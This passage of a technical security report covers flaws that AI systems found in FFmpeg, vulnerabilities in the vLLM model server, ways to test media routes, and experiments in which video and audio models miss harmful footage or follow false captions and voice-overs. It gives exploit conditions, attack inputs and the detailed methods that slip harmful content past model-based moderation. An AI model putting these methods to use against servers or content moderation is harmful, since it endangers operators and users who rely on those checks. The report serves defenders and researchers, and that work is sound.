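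An attacker can choose all 640 bytes, which makes the flaw more dangerous than the one in H.264. JFrog scored it 8.8 out of 10 and used a 50 KB video to run commands on a Jellyfin server and on Nextcloud, a file-storage system. The demonstration depended on several conditions:

- The exploit needed fixed memory addresses, so JFrog turned off address space layout randomisation (ASLR), which changes them each time a program runs. With ASLR on, the Linux default, the exploit fails.
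- JFrog had to fit the file to the exact arrangement of memory in the target. This depended on the FFmpeg build, the options used to start it, and even the length of the video's file path.
- Nextcloud was vulnerable only if its administrator had turned on video previews, which are optional.

An attacker might get around ASLR with a second flaw that reveals memory addresses. JFrog found a leak in another FFmpeg decoder, but it works only with particular settings, and the company didn't demonstrate an attack using both flaws.

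Crashing a program is much easier than running commands through it. The PixelSmash file crashed several video players and photo managers, and it crashed vLLM in all three attempts. The method for running commands didn't work on vLLM, because the FFmpeg version there arranged memory differently and the data JFrog wanted to overwrite was out of reach. JFrog thinks other methods might work but hasn't shown one.

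### Comparing the searches of 2026

In June, Depthfirst announced 21 flaws it had found in FFmpeg. Its system maps where outside data enters the program, follows that data through the code, and produces an input to confirm each flaw. The search cost about $1,000, or less than $50 per flaw, and some of the flaws were 15 to 20 years old. The most serious, according to HEAL Security's *21 0-Day Vulnerabilities in FFmpeg Enables Remote Code Execution Attacks*, is a memory overflow that a single 183-byte network packet can trigger. According to VPNCentral's *21 FFmpeg zero-days expose media systems to remote code execution risk*, the risk is mainly to systems that open RTSP streams, such as live feeds from security cameras. A service that accepts only uploaded files may never run the code that handles them.

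On 27 August, AISLE, another company with an AI system for code review, reported six high- or critical-severity flaws in FFmpeg, scored from 7.1 to 9.8. One had been there for 19 years. The flaw that scored 9.8 is in the reader for RIST, a live video protocol. The reader copied all the data it received without checking that the buffer was large enough. Most of the other flaws are in code that writes files or packages video for sending. Earlier that month, AISLE had reported 21 issues unrelated to depthfirst's. One was an overflow that a malicious subtitle file could trigger, and another made FFmpeg run forever.

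| Finder | Flaws | Method | Cost of search | Severity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carlini and colleagues | H.264 slice flaw and several others | Model reads code and runs tests | About $10,000 | H.264 flaw not critical, hard to exploit |
| depthfirst | 21 | AI agents trace data and confirm each flaw with an input | About $1,000 | Worst flaw allows memory corruption from a network stream |
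| JFrog | PixelSmash | Not published | Not published | 8.8; code execution under special conditions |
| AISLE, 27 August | 6 high or critical | Several AI models review code | Not published | 7.1 to 9.8 |

Depthfirst's advertised claim that it spent a tenth of what Anthropic did doesn't show that its system is ten times as efficient. The two companies used different models at different times, Anthropic didn't publish a total for its FFmpeg findings, and a count would give equal weight to minor and serious flaws. The severity scores are also a poor guide to the risk for a particular service. For a service that accepts AVI uploads but never opens RIST streams, PixelSmash, scored 8.8, matters more than the flaw scored 9.8.

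### Do code-reading models find what fuzzers miss?

Carlini and colleagues write that every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed the H.264 flaw, and they see this as evidence of a qualitative difference between language models and earlier tools. The argument is strong for that flaw, because a fuzzer has to construct 65,536 slices to expose it, while someone reading the code can simply notice that 65,535 has two meanings.

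Broader evidence also favours the models. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand projects from the OSS-Fuzz collection. It produced 595 crashes in the two lowest of five severity classes and took full control of ten fully patched programs. Outside media software, the code-analysis program radare2 received 372 reports from Anthropic's scanner, although the project already used fuzzing and AddressSanitizer. Its maintainer, pancake (2026), writes in *Myths in R2Land* that none of them looked like a false positive. *90 Days Later* (Typanski, 2026) describes how Zeek, a network-monitoring program that OSS-Fuzz also covers, published 74 security advisories within a few months while its team was scanning the code with language models.

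But a fuzzer could have found many of the flaws that models found. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-SC8JK49A · ffmpeg/ffmpeg* describes one in the decoder for Dirac, another video format. An 83-byte file makes the decoder write 18,432 bytes past the end of a buffer. Anthropic reproduced the fault with FFmpeg's existing Dirac fuzz target, so a fuzzer could have produced that file, and the model's advantage was finding it first. In two other cases, Anthropic's *ANT-2026-N0ZPQQQ6 · ffmpeg/ffmpeg* and *ANT-2026-NGTJ413W · ffmpeg/ffmpeg*, input from a fuzzer triggered the flaw credited to the model. Some of the flaws AISLE found are in code that a decoder's fuzz target doesn't call, so they are little evidence of how well the fuzzer works.

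OSS-Fuzz also still finds faults in FFmpeg. In May 2026, FFmpeg's *Commit graph* credited it with finding a file that made an old video decoder do a great deal of computation for very little input. The maintainers fixed this by making the decoder check the data's length first and reject data much too short to contain a frame. They don't always have time to fix what OSS-Fuzz reports. In August 2025, Niedermayer (2025) counted 57 open OSS-Fuzz issues, 17 of them security vulnerabilities, and said the stream of reports had helped delay FFmpeg 8.0.

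Two later attempts to find the H.264 flaw help show how difficult it was to find. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 three runs each. Both models pointed to the same general area of the parser, but neither identified the cause. Rawat's system, which combines a language model with formal logic rules, did identify it. However, Rawat ran the system after Anthropic had published the answer, and told it to concentrate on unlimited counters and mismatched integer types, the two ingredients of the flaw. Even then, the logic rules flagged a different counter, and the language model found the right one while reading the surrounding code. Rawat's result is therefore good evidence that such a system can explain a known kind of flaw, but weaker evidence that it would have discovered this one.

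None of these projects tested a fuzzer and a model with the same budget on the same version of FFmpeg, so it is unknown how much more a model finds per dollar. A tester can use both. A model can point out suspicious code and write a fuzz target for it, a fuzzer can try millions of input variations, and AddressSanitizer can check the results of both.

### Can an attacker reach the flaw in a given service?

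AddressSanitizer can show that a particular version of FFmpeg mishandles a particular file. Whether an attacker can use that file against an AI service depends on which copy of FFmpeg the service runs, which codecs and containers it accepts, and whether another program converts the file first. For example, FFmpeg doesn't accept MagicYUV in an MP4 container, so a service that accepts only genuine MP4 files isn't exposed to PixelSmash through uploads. Checking for the ".mp4" extension isn't enough, because FFmpeg normally identifies the container from the file's contents.

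A tester with access to the server should list every copy of FFmpeg on it, because the command-line program, PyAV and the image library OpenCV may each use a different one. JFrog's vLLM test used version 4.4 of FFmpeg's codec library, while its Jellyfin test used FFmpeg 7.1.3. The tester can then run the report's test file on an isolated copy of the service, if possible with AddressSanitizer, to see whether the file reaches the faulty code.

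Outside testers can learn less, but they can upload a harmless MagicYUV video. If the service describes the picture correctly, it can decode MagicYUV, though its decoder may already be patched. If the service rejects the video, the tester should try a common codec in the same container to see whether the codec or the container caused the rejection.

### Fewer codecs, isolation and patching

An operator can remove decoders that the service doesn't need. The media server Plex builds FFmpeg with a short list of permitted decoders, and JFrog found no other project that did so. A build with only the H.264, H.265, VP9 and AV1 decoders would have avoided PixelSmash, but not the H.264 slice flaw. Limits on frame size and slice count help protect the remaining decoders.

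Isolation limits the damage from flaws that nobody has found yet. PyAV runs FFmpeg inside the vLLM process, so a bad file can stop the model for every user. If decoding runs in a separate process, the file stops only that process. Code execution is also a realistic concern, since researchers have reached a JPEG2000 flaw through vLLM. To guard against it, the decoding process should run in a sandbox with no network access or secrets and with strict limits on memory and time. It should return only frames and sound, and the main program should check their dimensions and length before using them. The service also shouldn't keep retrying a file that crashed the decoder. JFrog calculated that automatic retries could multiply the cost of each malicious upload, by about 14 times with Amazon Lambda's default settings.

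Patching FFmpeg takes time and more than one update. JFrog reported PixelSmash to FFmpeg on 13 May 2026, and version 8.1.2 fixed it on 17 June. Packages that bundle FFmpeg then had to release their own updates. An operator who updates only the FFmpeg command-line program may still have the old code inside PyAV or OpenCV. Julia's *FFMPEG_jll*, a list of advisories for one package that bundles FFmpeg, also includes high-severity flaws that affect every FFmpeg release from 4.4 until 9.0, including 8.1.2. Version 9.0 fixes them.

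## Vulnerability reports from model-serving software

Serving software receives the user's request, fetches the media, calls the decoder and passes the results to the model. Many serving flaws arise because two routes into the same program treat the same file differently, whereas a decoder flaw is usually a mistake inside one function. The public record is particularly full for vLLM, because anyone can read its code and its maintainers publish advisories. Most of these reports have a severity score and a CVE number, which is a public identifier for a known vulnerability.

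### An error message and an old decoder

CVE-2026-22778, which became public in February 2026, let an attacker run commands on a vLLM server by sending it a link to a video. The attack combined two flaws. Red Hat rates the vulnerability's severity 9.8 out of 10 (*CVE-2026-22778*).

The first was in an error message that vLLM sent back to users. When vLLM's image library couldn't identify a file, the message included the memory address of the object that held the file's bytes. The address undermines ASLR, the random arrangement of memory that JFrog had to turn off for its PixelSmash demonstration. According to *CVE-2026-22778* in the US National Vulnerability Database, the leak cuts the guesses needed to locate memory from about 4 billion to about 8. A wrong guess usually crashes the program, so the leak makes an otherwise impractical attack feasible.

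The second flaw was in the video decoder. vLLM used OpenCV to read videos, and OpenCV's package contained a copy of FFmpeg 5.1 with a faulty JPEG2000 decoder. JPEG2000 video can store colour at half the width and half the height of brightness, so each colour buffer is a quarter the size of the brightness buffer. The file also declares which channel is which. The decoder trusted that declaration without checking that the data would fit, so a false one could make it write the brightness data into a colour buffer. For a frame W pixels wide and H high, the excess is

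W·H − (W/2)·(H/2) = 0.75·W·H bytes.

The example in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026) overflows by 7,200 bytes, compared with 640 for PixelSmash.

The vulnerability chain affects vLLM from version 0.8.3 until 0.14.1, but only on servers that run a video model. A default installation doesn't require a login, and setting an access key didn't prevent the attack, because one route processed the media before checking the key.

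vLLM's developers fixed both halves. They stripped memory addresses from error messages and moved to a newer OpenCV, as OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk* explains. Either change breaks the chain, but each leaves something behind without the other. With only the messages cleaned, a bad video could still crash the server, and with only the decoder updated, the leak would be ready for the next memory flaw. OX Security advises operators who can't update to turn off video.

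Wiz's *CVE-2025-9951* dates the decoder flaw's disclosure to 8 September 2025, almost five months before the vLLM entry appeared in NVD. During that time, a tester could have found the problem by listing the copies of FFmpeg on the server and looking up their versions. The flaw's original score, listed as 7.2 in OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025), might not have caused alarm. It was based on the assumption that an attack would be complex and require some privileges. vLLM removed both obstacles by leaking an address and accepting videos from anyone. The vLLM entry's score uses a different version of the scoring system, so the two scores can't be compared exactly.

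### The leak that came back

The developers added the function that strips addresses on 9 January 2026 and applied it to the routes that imitate OpenAI's interface. Six days later, they added routes that imitate Anthropic's interface and return the raw error text. They repeated the mistake in a token-counting route in March and in live speech recognition in May. Kai Aizen, the researcher who reported the problem, found five such places in the code on 26 May, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3408* (2026). The flaw has its own identifier, CVE-2026-54236, and a severity score of 5.3.

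vLLM did have a general error handler that cleaned messages, but it handled only errors that individual routes let through. The new routes caught their errors first and wrote their own replies. Aizen recommended cleaning every outgoing error at one final point, so that a developer who adds a route doesn't have to remember to do it.

The cleaning function was also too narrow, because it looked only for memory addresses. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package* describes a later flaw in which the function let replies to malformed requests reveal internal file paths and a username. A simple regression test for both problems would send a broken image and a malformed request to every route, then search the replies for addresses and paths.

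### Thirty-two frames on one path, no limit on the other

vLLM accepts a video either as an ordinary file or as a list of separate JPEG images inside the request. The code that loaded files kept 32 frames by default. The code that loaded lists decoded every image it received, so one request could exhaust the server's memory. This is CVE-2026-34755, which version 0.19.0 fixes.

A decoded 640×480 frame takes 640 × 480 × 3 = 921,600 bytes, so 32 frames take 29 MB and 5,000 take 4.6 GB. vLLM then copied all the frames into a single array, which brought the total for 5,000 frames to about 9.2 GB. At 1080p, 5,000 frames would need 31 GB before the copy and 62 GB after it.

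Corgea's *vLLM*, an advisory page from a code-scanning company, estimates that the 5,000 compressed frames take only about 100 KB. That can't be right, because it allows 20 bytes per image and a JPEG's headers alone take more. A blank 640×480 JPEG probably takes a few kilobytes, which would put the request in the tens of megabytes. The attack still expands the attacker's data more than a hundredfold, but an ordinary limit on request size would help more than the estimate implies.

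A second record, CVE-2026-5497, describes a flaw in the same function. Its version range and score differ, so an operator could easily take it for a new problem.

| | CVE-2026-34755 | CVE-2026-5497 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Issued by | GitHub | huntr, a bug-bounty platform |
| Published | 6 April 2026 | 11 June 2026 |
| First affected version | 0.7.0 | 0.8.0, or unspecified |
| First fixed version | 0.19.0 | 0.19.0 |
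| Privileges an attacker needs | Low | None |
| Score | 6.5 | 7.5 |

CVE-2026-5497 and CVE-2026-34755 are the same flaw in vLLM. OSV's *CVE-2026-5497* (2026) links to the code change that Corgea lists as the fix for CVE-2026-34755. The severity scores differ because one issuer assumed that the attacker needs an account and the other didn't. vLLM has no login by default, so the score of 7.5, which assumes no account, fits a default server better.

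The first affected version is less certain. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-34755* (2026) lists 0.7.0, NVD's *CVE-2026-5497* (2026) lists "0.8.0 and later", and Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-5497* (2026) doesn't specify one. An operator still running 0.7 should assume it is affected or test an isolated copy.

### Other flaws in multimodal serving

The table covers other reports from 2025 and 2026. All concern vLLM except the first, which is about LMDeploy, a similar program from Shanghai AI Laboratory. Fetching an internal address counts as an unexpected error here because it usually causes a leak.

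| Modality | Stage | Failure | What went wrong | Identifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image | Fetching | Unexpected error | LMDeploy fetched addresses inside the operator's network | CVE-2026-33626 |
| Image, video, sound | Fetching | Unexpected error | The address check and the download code read the same address differently | CVE-2026-24779 |
| Image, sound | Fetching | Unexpected error | The loader for MiMo models skipped the address and file checks | CVE-2026-73560 |
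| Sound | Fetching | Resource exhaustion | vLLM read the whole upload before checking its size | CVE-2026-55646 |
| Sound | Decoding | Resource exhaustion | The chat route lacked the transcription route's duration limit | CVE-2026-57173 |
| Video | Decoding | Resource exhaustion | A request could choose a graphics-card decoder for which vLLM had reserved no memory | CVE-2026-69147 |
| Video | Selection and resizing | Resource exhaustion | A request could raise the frame limit for Qwen models | CVE-2026-105758 |
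| Image | Selection and resizing | Model confusion | vLLM ignored stored rotation and mishandled transparency | CVE-2026-12491 |
| Sound | Selection and resizing | Model confusion | vLLM mixed channels differently from ordinary players | CVE-2026-34760 |
| Image | Encoding | Unexpected error | A 1×1 image crashed servers running Idefics3 models | CVE-2026-22773 |
| Sound | Encoding | Resource exhaustion | One recording of the maximum length could crash a server running Phi-4 | CVE-2026-115913 |
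| Precomputed embeddings | Encoding | Unexpected error | Malformed tensors could corrupt memory | CVE-2025-62164 |
| Text | Encoding | Unexpected error | Text that spelled an image or video placeholder, with no media attached, crashed the worker | CVE-2026-44222 |
| Any media | Encoding | Unexpected error | Two caches fell out of step after a rejected request, and a later request crashed the engine | CVE-2026-105753 |

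None of these vulnerabilities is prompt injection. The placeholder flaw comes closest because user text acts as a control signal, but the serving program misinterprets that text before the model runs.

The sound-mixing flaw is the clearest case of ordinary software giving a model different audio from what a person hears. vLLM's audio library averaged all channels equally when it mixed a recording down to one channel, whereas the international standard gives channels different weights, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-34760* (2026). In a six-channel file, the deep-bass channel would make up a sixth of the result. Someone listening on ordinary speakers might hear almost nothing from that channel, so a human moderator could approve a recording without hearing the words the model receives. Version 0.18.0 fixes the flaw.

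vLLM caches processed images to avoid encoding them again, and identifies each one by a key. Ecosyste.ms' *Security Advisories for vllm in pypi* lists a flaw, present until version 0.31.0, in which the cache can treat two different images as the same if their files' metadata contains the same image ID. A tester can check for this by giving a red square and a blue square the same ID, sending one after the other, and asking for the colour each time.

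Several fixes needed more than one attempt. According to NixOS, a Linux project that tracks vulnerabilities, the developers first dealt with malformed tensors (the arrays of numbers that hold embeddings) by turning the feature off by default, but this left the fault in place for anyone who turned it on. A later fix added a check that relied on a setting shared by the whole program. When two sets of embeddings loaded at once, one could switch off the check while the other still needed it.

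The fix for internal addresses had a similar gap. It checked each address with one parser, but one of the two loading functions downloaded media with a library that used a different one. Averlon's *CVE-2026-25960* describes this bypass, which version 0.17.0 fixes. The MiMo loader later turned out to download media itself, without any check.

### Testing every route with the same file

The recurring fault in these reports is a limit that protects one route but not another. vLLM's audio limit is an example. The 25 MB sound file that expanded to 14.9 GB held 8.7 hours of audio at a very low bit rate, according to another entry in Corgea's *vLLM* collection. vLLM now limits audio to 600 seconds by default, but at first only the transcription route applied the limit. The chat route called the same decoder without it until version 0.24.0.

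A test team can look for such gaps with a grid. The rows are the ways media can enter: a web address, a file embedded in a chat request, a list of frames, a transcription upload, a token-counting request and a batch job. The columns are the protections, such as limits on upload size, duration, frame count and decoded bytes, and a check on web addresses. Six routes and five protections make 30 cells, though some won't apply. Each cell needs one request just inside the limit and one just outside it, so the grid takes at most 60 requests and can run before every release.

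To test a limit of 32 frames, a tester can send 32 and then 64 small images through each route. If the limit works, the service should either reject the second request or process the same number of tokens for both. If the service reports token counts and the count nearly doubles, the route isn't enforcing the limit. Sending 5,000 frames, as an attacker would, would expose the same fault but might also take down the server.

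Token counting belongs in the grid even though it never runs the model. In the Qwen case, 74 extra bytes of settings in a token-counting request raised the server's peak memory from 2,271 to 13,629 MiB, according to GitLab. The developers had been preparing a limit on the number-of-frames setting, but these models used the maximum-number-of-frames setting instead. The tester should therefore repeat the grid with every user-adjustable media setting at its highest accepted value.

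A size limit can also be applied too late. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-55646* (2026) describes how vLLM versions 0.22.0 and 0.23.0 read an entire speech upload into memory before applying the documented 25 MB limit. An outside tester who sent a 2 GB file would have seen a correct rejection, so only a record of memory use would have revealed the problem.

Changing the model can also expose a server to new attacks. *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* (Ferris, 2026) reports that Nemotron-VL's image code bypassed vLLM's guard against images that expand enormously when decoded. The flaw affected versions from 0.10.2 until the fix in 0.25.0. An operator running an affected version who passed every test with Qwen and then switched to Nemotron-VL would have lost that protection, even with no change to vLLM itself.

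The best repair is to put each limit in a function that every route must call. Adding the missing check to one route fixes the reported case, but the next route added may omit it.

### How common the flaws are, and whether anyone used them

Counting advisories is a poor way to measure security. Corgea lists 100 for vLLM, but it marks six as duplicates, and more than 20 CVE numbers appear twice. The list also omits CVE-2026-22778, the most serious flaw discussed above. Even an accurate count would partly measure how hard people had looked for flaws. Outsiders can read vLLM's code and publish what they find, while a company that runs its own closed software may fix the same mistakes without telling anyone.

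The number of exposed servers is equally uncertain. OX Security's headline refers to millions of AI servers, but its article cites three million downloads a month. One organisation may download a package many times, and many vLLM servers don't run a video model.

A report may also demonstrate only part of an attack. vuln.today describes a flaw involving EPS, an old printing format, that could lead vLLM to run an attacker's commands. The researchers demonstrated this only through the image loader and traced the path from a web request to the loader by reading the code. This is good evidence of a fault in the loader, but weaker evidence that an outsider could reach it on a particular server.

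Most of these records don't establish whether anyone attacked a real system. The exploitation field in the JPEG2000 record reads "poc", meaning a demonstration exists. The same field in MITRE's *CVE-2026-34760*, the record for the sound-mixing flaw, reads "none", but the US cybersecurity agency CISA entered that value one day after publication.

Sysdig, a security company, recorded an attempt to exploit the LMDeploy flaw on one of its decoy servers 12 hours and 31 minutes after GitHub published the advisory. Over eight minutes, the attacker used the image loader to probe the cloud provider's internal information service, two databases and an administrative page. The attempt on the decoy does not show how many real servers the attacker reached.

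## Experiments on content that models miss or misread

A model can describe a video incorrectly even when the serving software fetches, decodes and resizes it correctly. Researchers have studied these errors in two kinds of experiment. In one, they add a few seconds of harmful footage to an ordinary video and ask the model whether the video contains it. In the other, they make the picture, sound and text contradict each other and record which one the model follows.

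### Harmful footage that five models didn't report

Cao and colleagues started with 200 ordinary videos and added violent, criminal or pornographic footage in three ways, each easy for a person to see:

- Replacement: a harmful clip takes the place of four seconds of the video, at a random point.
- Inset: a harmful clip plays in the bottom-right corner throughout, at a fifth of the frame's width and height.
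- Overlay: a half-transparent harmful clip covers every frame.

They then asked five open models a direct question, such as "Does this video contain violence?", and counted every "no" as an omission. The table shows how often each model answered "no", averaged over the three kinds of footage.

| Model | Replacement | Inset | Overlay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 95% | 90% | 82% |
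| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 100% | 71% | 100% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-32B | 93% | 79% | 76% |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 97% | 99% | 93% |
| ShareGPT4Video | 98% | 98% | 95% |

The averages hide some large differences. LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B missed 97% of the violent insets but only 41% of the pornographic ones.

Cao and colleagues are mainly worried about people who rely on summaries. A direct question tells the model what to look for, so these models would probably leave the footage out of a summary at least as often as they miss it when asked directly. Some of the "yes" answers were right for the wrong reason. Asked when the harmful event happened and what it looked like, the models got the time wrong in all nine cases printed in the paper. One answer put the event almost 103 minutes into a video that lasts 2 minutes 39 seconds, and several descriptions matched harmless parts of the original video.

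The researchers tie each method to a different weakness. The replacement clip exploits sparse sampling, because it may fall between two sampled frames. The inset exploits token compression, because it covers only 4% of the frame, or about eight tokens in a 14×14 grid and two after the model shrinks the grid to 7×7. The overlay fills every frame, so neither explanation fits it well, and the researchers conclude that the language model gives too little weight to visual tokens. Their main evidence is that one model's encoder, run on its own, recognised harmful videos that the complete model missed. This evidence is inconclusive, because a bias in the complete model against answering "yes" would produce the same gap. The complete model has to answer "yes", whereas a classifier that reads the encoder's output only has to separate harmful from harmless videos.

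Such reluctance could also inflate the rates in the table. LLaVA-Video-7B's omission rate fell below 20% once the inset took up half the frame's width and height, so the model can recognise the footage when it is large enough. Enlarging the inset to as much as 30% of the width and height barely changed the results for VideoLLaMA2 and ShareGPT4Video, so their rates near 100% may partly reflect a tendency to answer "no".

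### How much can frame sampling explain?

If a sampler takes a frame every s seconds and a clip of d seconds starts at a random time, the chance that the clip falls entirely between two frames is roughly

P(miss) = 1 − d/s, or zero if d is at least s.

For a four-second clip and frames eight seconds apart, that is one half. The gap between frames depends on the length of the video and the number of frames. The next table shows the gap for evenly spaced frames that include the first and last.

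| Video length | Frames | Gap between frames | Chance of missing a 4-second clip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 minute | 16 | 4.0 s | 0% |
| 2 minutes | 32 | 3.9 s | 0% |
| 2 minutes | 16 | 8.0 s | 50% |
| 2 minutes | 8 | 17.1 s | 77% |
| 10 minutes | 32 | 19.4 s | 79% |
| 10 minutes | 16 | 40.0 s | 90% |

The models omitted the four-second replacement clip in 93% to 100% of videos. Sampling alone would cause a 93% omission rate only if the sampled frames were about 57 seconds apart, which means two or three frames from a two-minute video. According to Cao and colleagues' survey, VideoLLaMA2 takes 8 or 16 frames, ShareGPT4Video takes 16, and LLaVA-Video takes one per second, which is too often to miss a four-second clip.

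Suppose a model takes 16 frames from each two-minute video and misses the harmful clip in 93 of 100 videos. In about 50 of the 100, it never receives a harmful frame. The other 43 misses must come from the 50 videos where it does receive one, so it answers "no" in about 86% of those.

The researchers ran a simulation to justify their choice of four seconds, with 10,000 random placements for each combination of clip length and frame count. With 16 frames, a clip shorter than 6% of the video contributes at most one frame, so the sample can still include the clip. Four seconds is above that threshold for a one-minute video, at 6.7% of its length, so a 16-frame sample would always include at least one frame of the clip. One of the printed examples also has a replacement that lasts 14 seconds, too long for a 16-frame sample of that video to miss.

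Sampling alone therefore explains about half of the omissions when 16 frames are sampled from a two-minute video, and none at 32 frames. It also explains why the model usually receives one harmful frame instead of several.

### The same test on newer models

Much the same group repeated the replacement test on a set of models that included three newer ones (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Prompt-Guided Sampling in Video Large Language Models*, updated August 2026). They gave each model 32 frames. In the 48 videos where they counted harmful frames, uniform sampling passed an average of 0.92 to the model. Yet with uniform sampling, Qwen3-VL missed the harmful footage in 97% of videos, Molmo2 in 96% and InternVL3.5 in 93%. The clips in that test also carried a faint pixel pattern meant to fool a different kind of sampler, but the pattern didn't change how many harmful frames uniform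 sampling kept.

The researchers replaced Qwen3-VL's sampler, which would normally take eight frames from a four-second clip, so these results don't show that the model would miss the clip in normal use.

*Sparse Evidence, Decoupled Decisions* (2026) tests why a model might overlook a harmful frame that it has received. A detector caught a harmful frame almost every time when it was shown alone. When eight harmless frames surrounded it, a detector reading the video as a whole caught it less than half the time. Scoring each frame separately and taking the highest score restored the detection rate, while averaging the same scores reduced it to zero. For example, if the harmful frame scores 0.9 and the other eight score 0.05 each, the average is only 0.14, which is below any sensible alarm threshold.

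Experiments with query-guided sampling give more evidence that models miss harmful frames when harmless ones far outnumber them. A query-guided sampler scores a large pool of frames by how well each matches the question and keeps the best. In the follow-up by Cao and colleagues, two such samplers kept an average of 3.5 to 3.8 of the four available harmful frames, which raised their share of the model's input from about 3% to 11%. The omission rate then averaged 17% with one sampler and 30% with the other. However, the researchers made the search much easier by using a description of the inserted clip as the query, which a moderator looking for any kind of harm can't do.

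The inset and overlay need another explanation, because the harmful footage is in every frame. In *Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?*, Zhu, Song and colleagues (2026) distinguish footage that the sampler never selects from footage that the model receives but loses during processing. They disabled token compression and concluded that it was discarding the harmful evidence in these cases. Their test supports the compression explanation more strongly than the original study did, because that study inferred it from the high omission rates for small insets.

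### Matched tests of conflicting picture and sound

A contradiction test needs matched versions of one clip, in which the sources agree, disagree or are missing, with the same question asked about each. If a model can identify barking from the sound alone but answers "bell" when the picture shows a bell, the picture has overridden a sound that the model can recognise. Without the sound-only version, the tester couldn't tell whether the model was just bad at recognising barks. The tester counts how many answers follow each source and how many report the conflict. Double's script can make such videos, but the benchmarks add the controls and the scoring.

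Chen, Chakka and colleagues (2025), in *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others*, built the MMA-Bench benchmark from 658 short clips in which a visible object makes the sound. They also made a copy of each clip with the soundtrack of a different event, such as footage of a church bell with a dog's bark. For each clip, they asked one question about the picture and one about the sound. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

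| Model | Picture, matched | Picture, swapped sound | Sound, matched | Sound, swapped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.9 | 95.3 | 60.4 | 25.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 94.9 | 94.1 | 59.2 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 92.9 | 83.7 | 57.4 | 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 76.7 | 58.7 | 46.6 | 25.2 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 56.4 | 36.1 | 36.1 | 18.5 |

The Gemini models' answers about the sound got much worse, while their answers about the picture barely changed. When Chen and colleagues replaced the soundtrack with silence, Flash-Lite still answered 59.2% of the sound questions correctly, the same as with the real sound. It could get that score just by guessing from the picture, so an ordinary accuracy test can be misleading.

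False text lowered some models' accuracy even more. Chen and colleagues put a short false caption before the question, such as one saying the video showed a vehicle. Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 37.8% on questions about the picture and from 46.6% to 12.0% on questions about the sound.

### Speech against text

Billa (2026), in *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, studied how often models trust a written transcript over the recording it claims to represent. The test has 57,602 items in eight languages. Each pairs a recorded sentence with a transcript in which one detail is wrong, such as "three cats" becoming "five cats". The prompt warns that the transcript may be incorrect and tells the model to answer from what it hears. Billa's measure, the text dominance ratio, is

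TDR = answers that follow the text ÷ (answers that follow the text + answers that follow the audio).

The ratio was 16.6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 23.2% for GPT-4o, 48.8% for the open model Ultravox and 63.2% for Qwen2-Audio. Billa tested whether the models were just bad at choosing between conflicting statements by replacing the recording with a speech recogniser's transcript, which gave the model two competing texts. Gemini then followed the wrong text 1.6% of the time and GPT-4o 0.9%.

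The two-text test left out about 7% of the items because the speech recogniser got the important word wrong. Those recordings may have been harder for the models too. But even if Gemini had followed the text on every one of them, its ratio on the remaining items would still have been about 10.6%. That is several times the two-text figure, so poor recordings can't account for the difference.

Language made a large difference. Gemini followed the false transcript in 8.1% of English items and 31.8% of Chinese ones, and GPT-4o followed it in 11.3% and 42.8%, respectively. A team that tests only in English could badly underestimate how often a model follows false transcripts. Qwen2-Audio showed the opposite pattern, with higher ratios for European languages.

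The order of the inputs also matters. Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wins the Conflict?*, tested Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox with synthetic speech on items adapted from Billa's. Qwen2-Audio followed the text about 70% of the time when the text came after the audio, but only about half the time when it came before, so some of its apparent preference for text was due to the text coming last. Ultravox favoured text in either order.

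When Cho and colleagues disabled the components that mattered most for processing text, the models followed the audio far more often. On items with a changed adjective, for example, Qwen2-Audio followed the audio 82% of the time, up from 33%. The model still had the information from the recording but wasn't using it. Cao and colleagues suspect something similar happens with video.

### Three-way conflicts and conflicts within one recording

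Models don't always favor text when their inputs conflict. In Piao, Chen and colleagues' *Tri-PvP* (2026), an image, a recording and a sentence each point to a different answer, such as three different animals. The question is open-ended and doesn't say which source to trust. Across five models and four versions of the test, the most common answer matched the image in 18 of 20 cases. Audio usually had the least influence, often below 10%.

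The four versions combine two kinds of image with two kinds of audio. The image is either a photograph, such as one of a cat, or a white page with a sentence saying there is a cat. The audio is either a natural sound, such as a meow, or a spoken sentence. Most models relied more on photographs than on images of text, but more on speech than on natural sounds. When the image was a photograph, Gemma 4 followed the audio in 0.9% of answers if it was a natural sound and 25.4% if it was speech. An attacker who controls the soundtrack is therefore likely to have more success with a false voice-over than with a false sound effect.

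Order had a large effect here too. When all three sources were statements, Gemma 4 followed the image 76% of the time if the image came first in the prompt and 17% if it came second. A tester who reports that a model favors images should also report where the images appeared in the prompt.

Speech in a recording can also mislead models about the background sound. Wang, Li and Yoshino (2026), in *One Waveform, Two Stories*, mixed background sounds with a voice that described them correctly or incorrectly. Qwen3-Omni identified the background sound in 84.6% of recordings without speech, 83.0% of those with a compatible claim, and only 39.8% of those where the voice contradicted the sound. Turning the voice down helped only partly. When it was ten decibels quieter than the background sound, the five models tested still chose the answer suggested by the voice in 39% to 66% of the relevant questions.

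Wang and colleagues included a test in which the voice came after the sounds, because it might have drowned them out in the other tests. The recording played two sounds, then a voice stated their order. Step-Audio-2-mini, an open audio model, was right 72.6% of the time without the voice, 96.8% when the voice gave the correct order and 7.5% when it gave the wrong one. The high score with a correct voice again shows that a test with consistent inputs reveals little.

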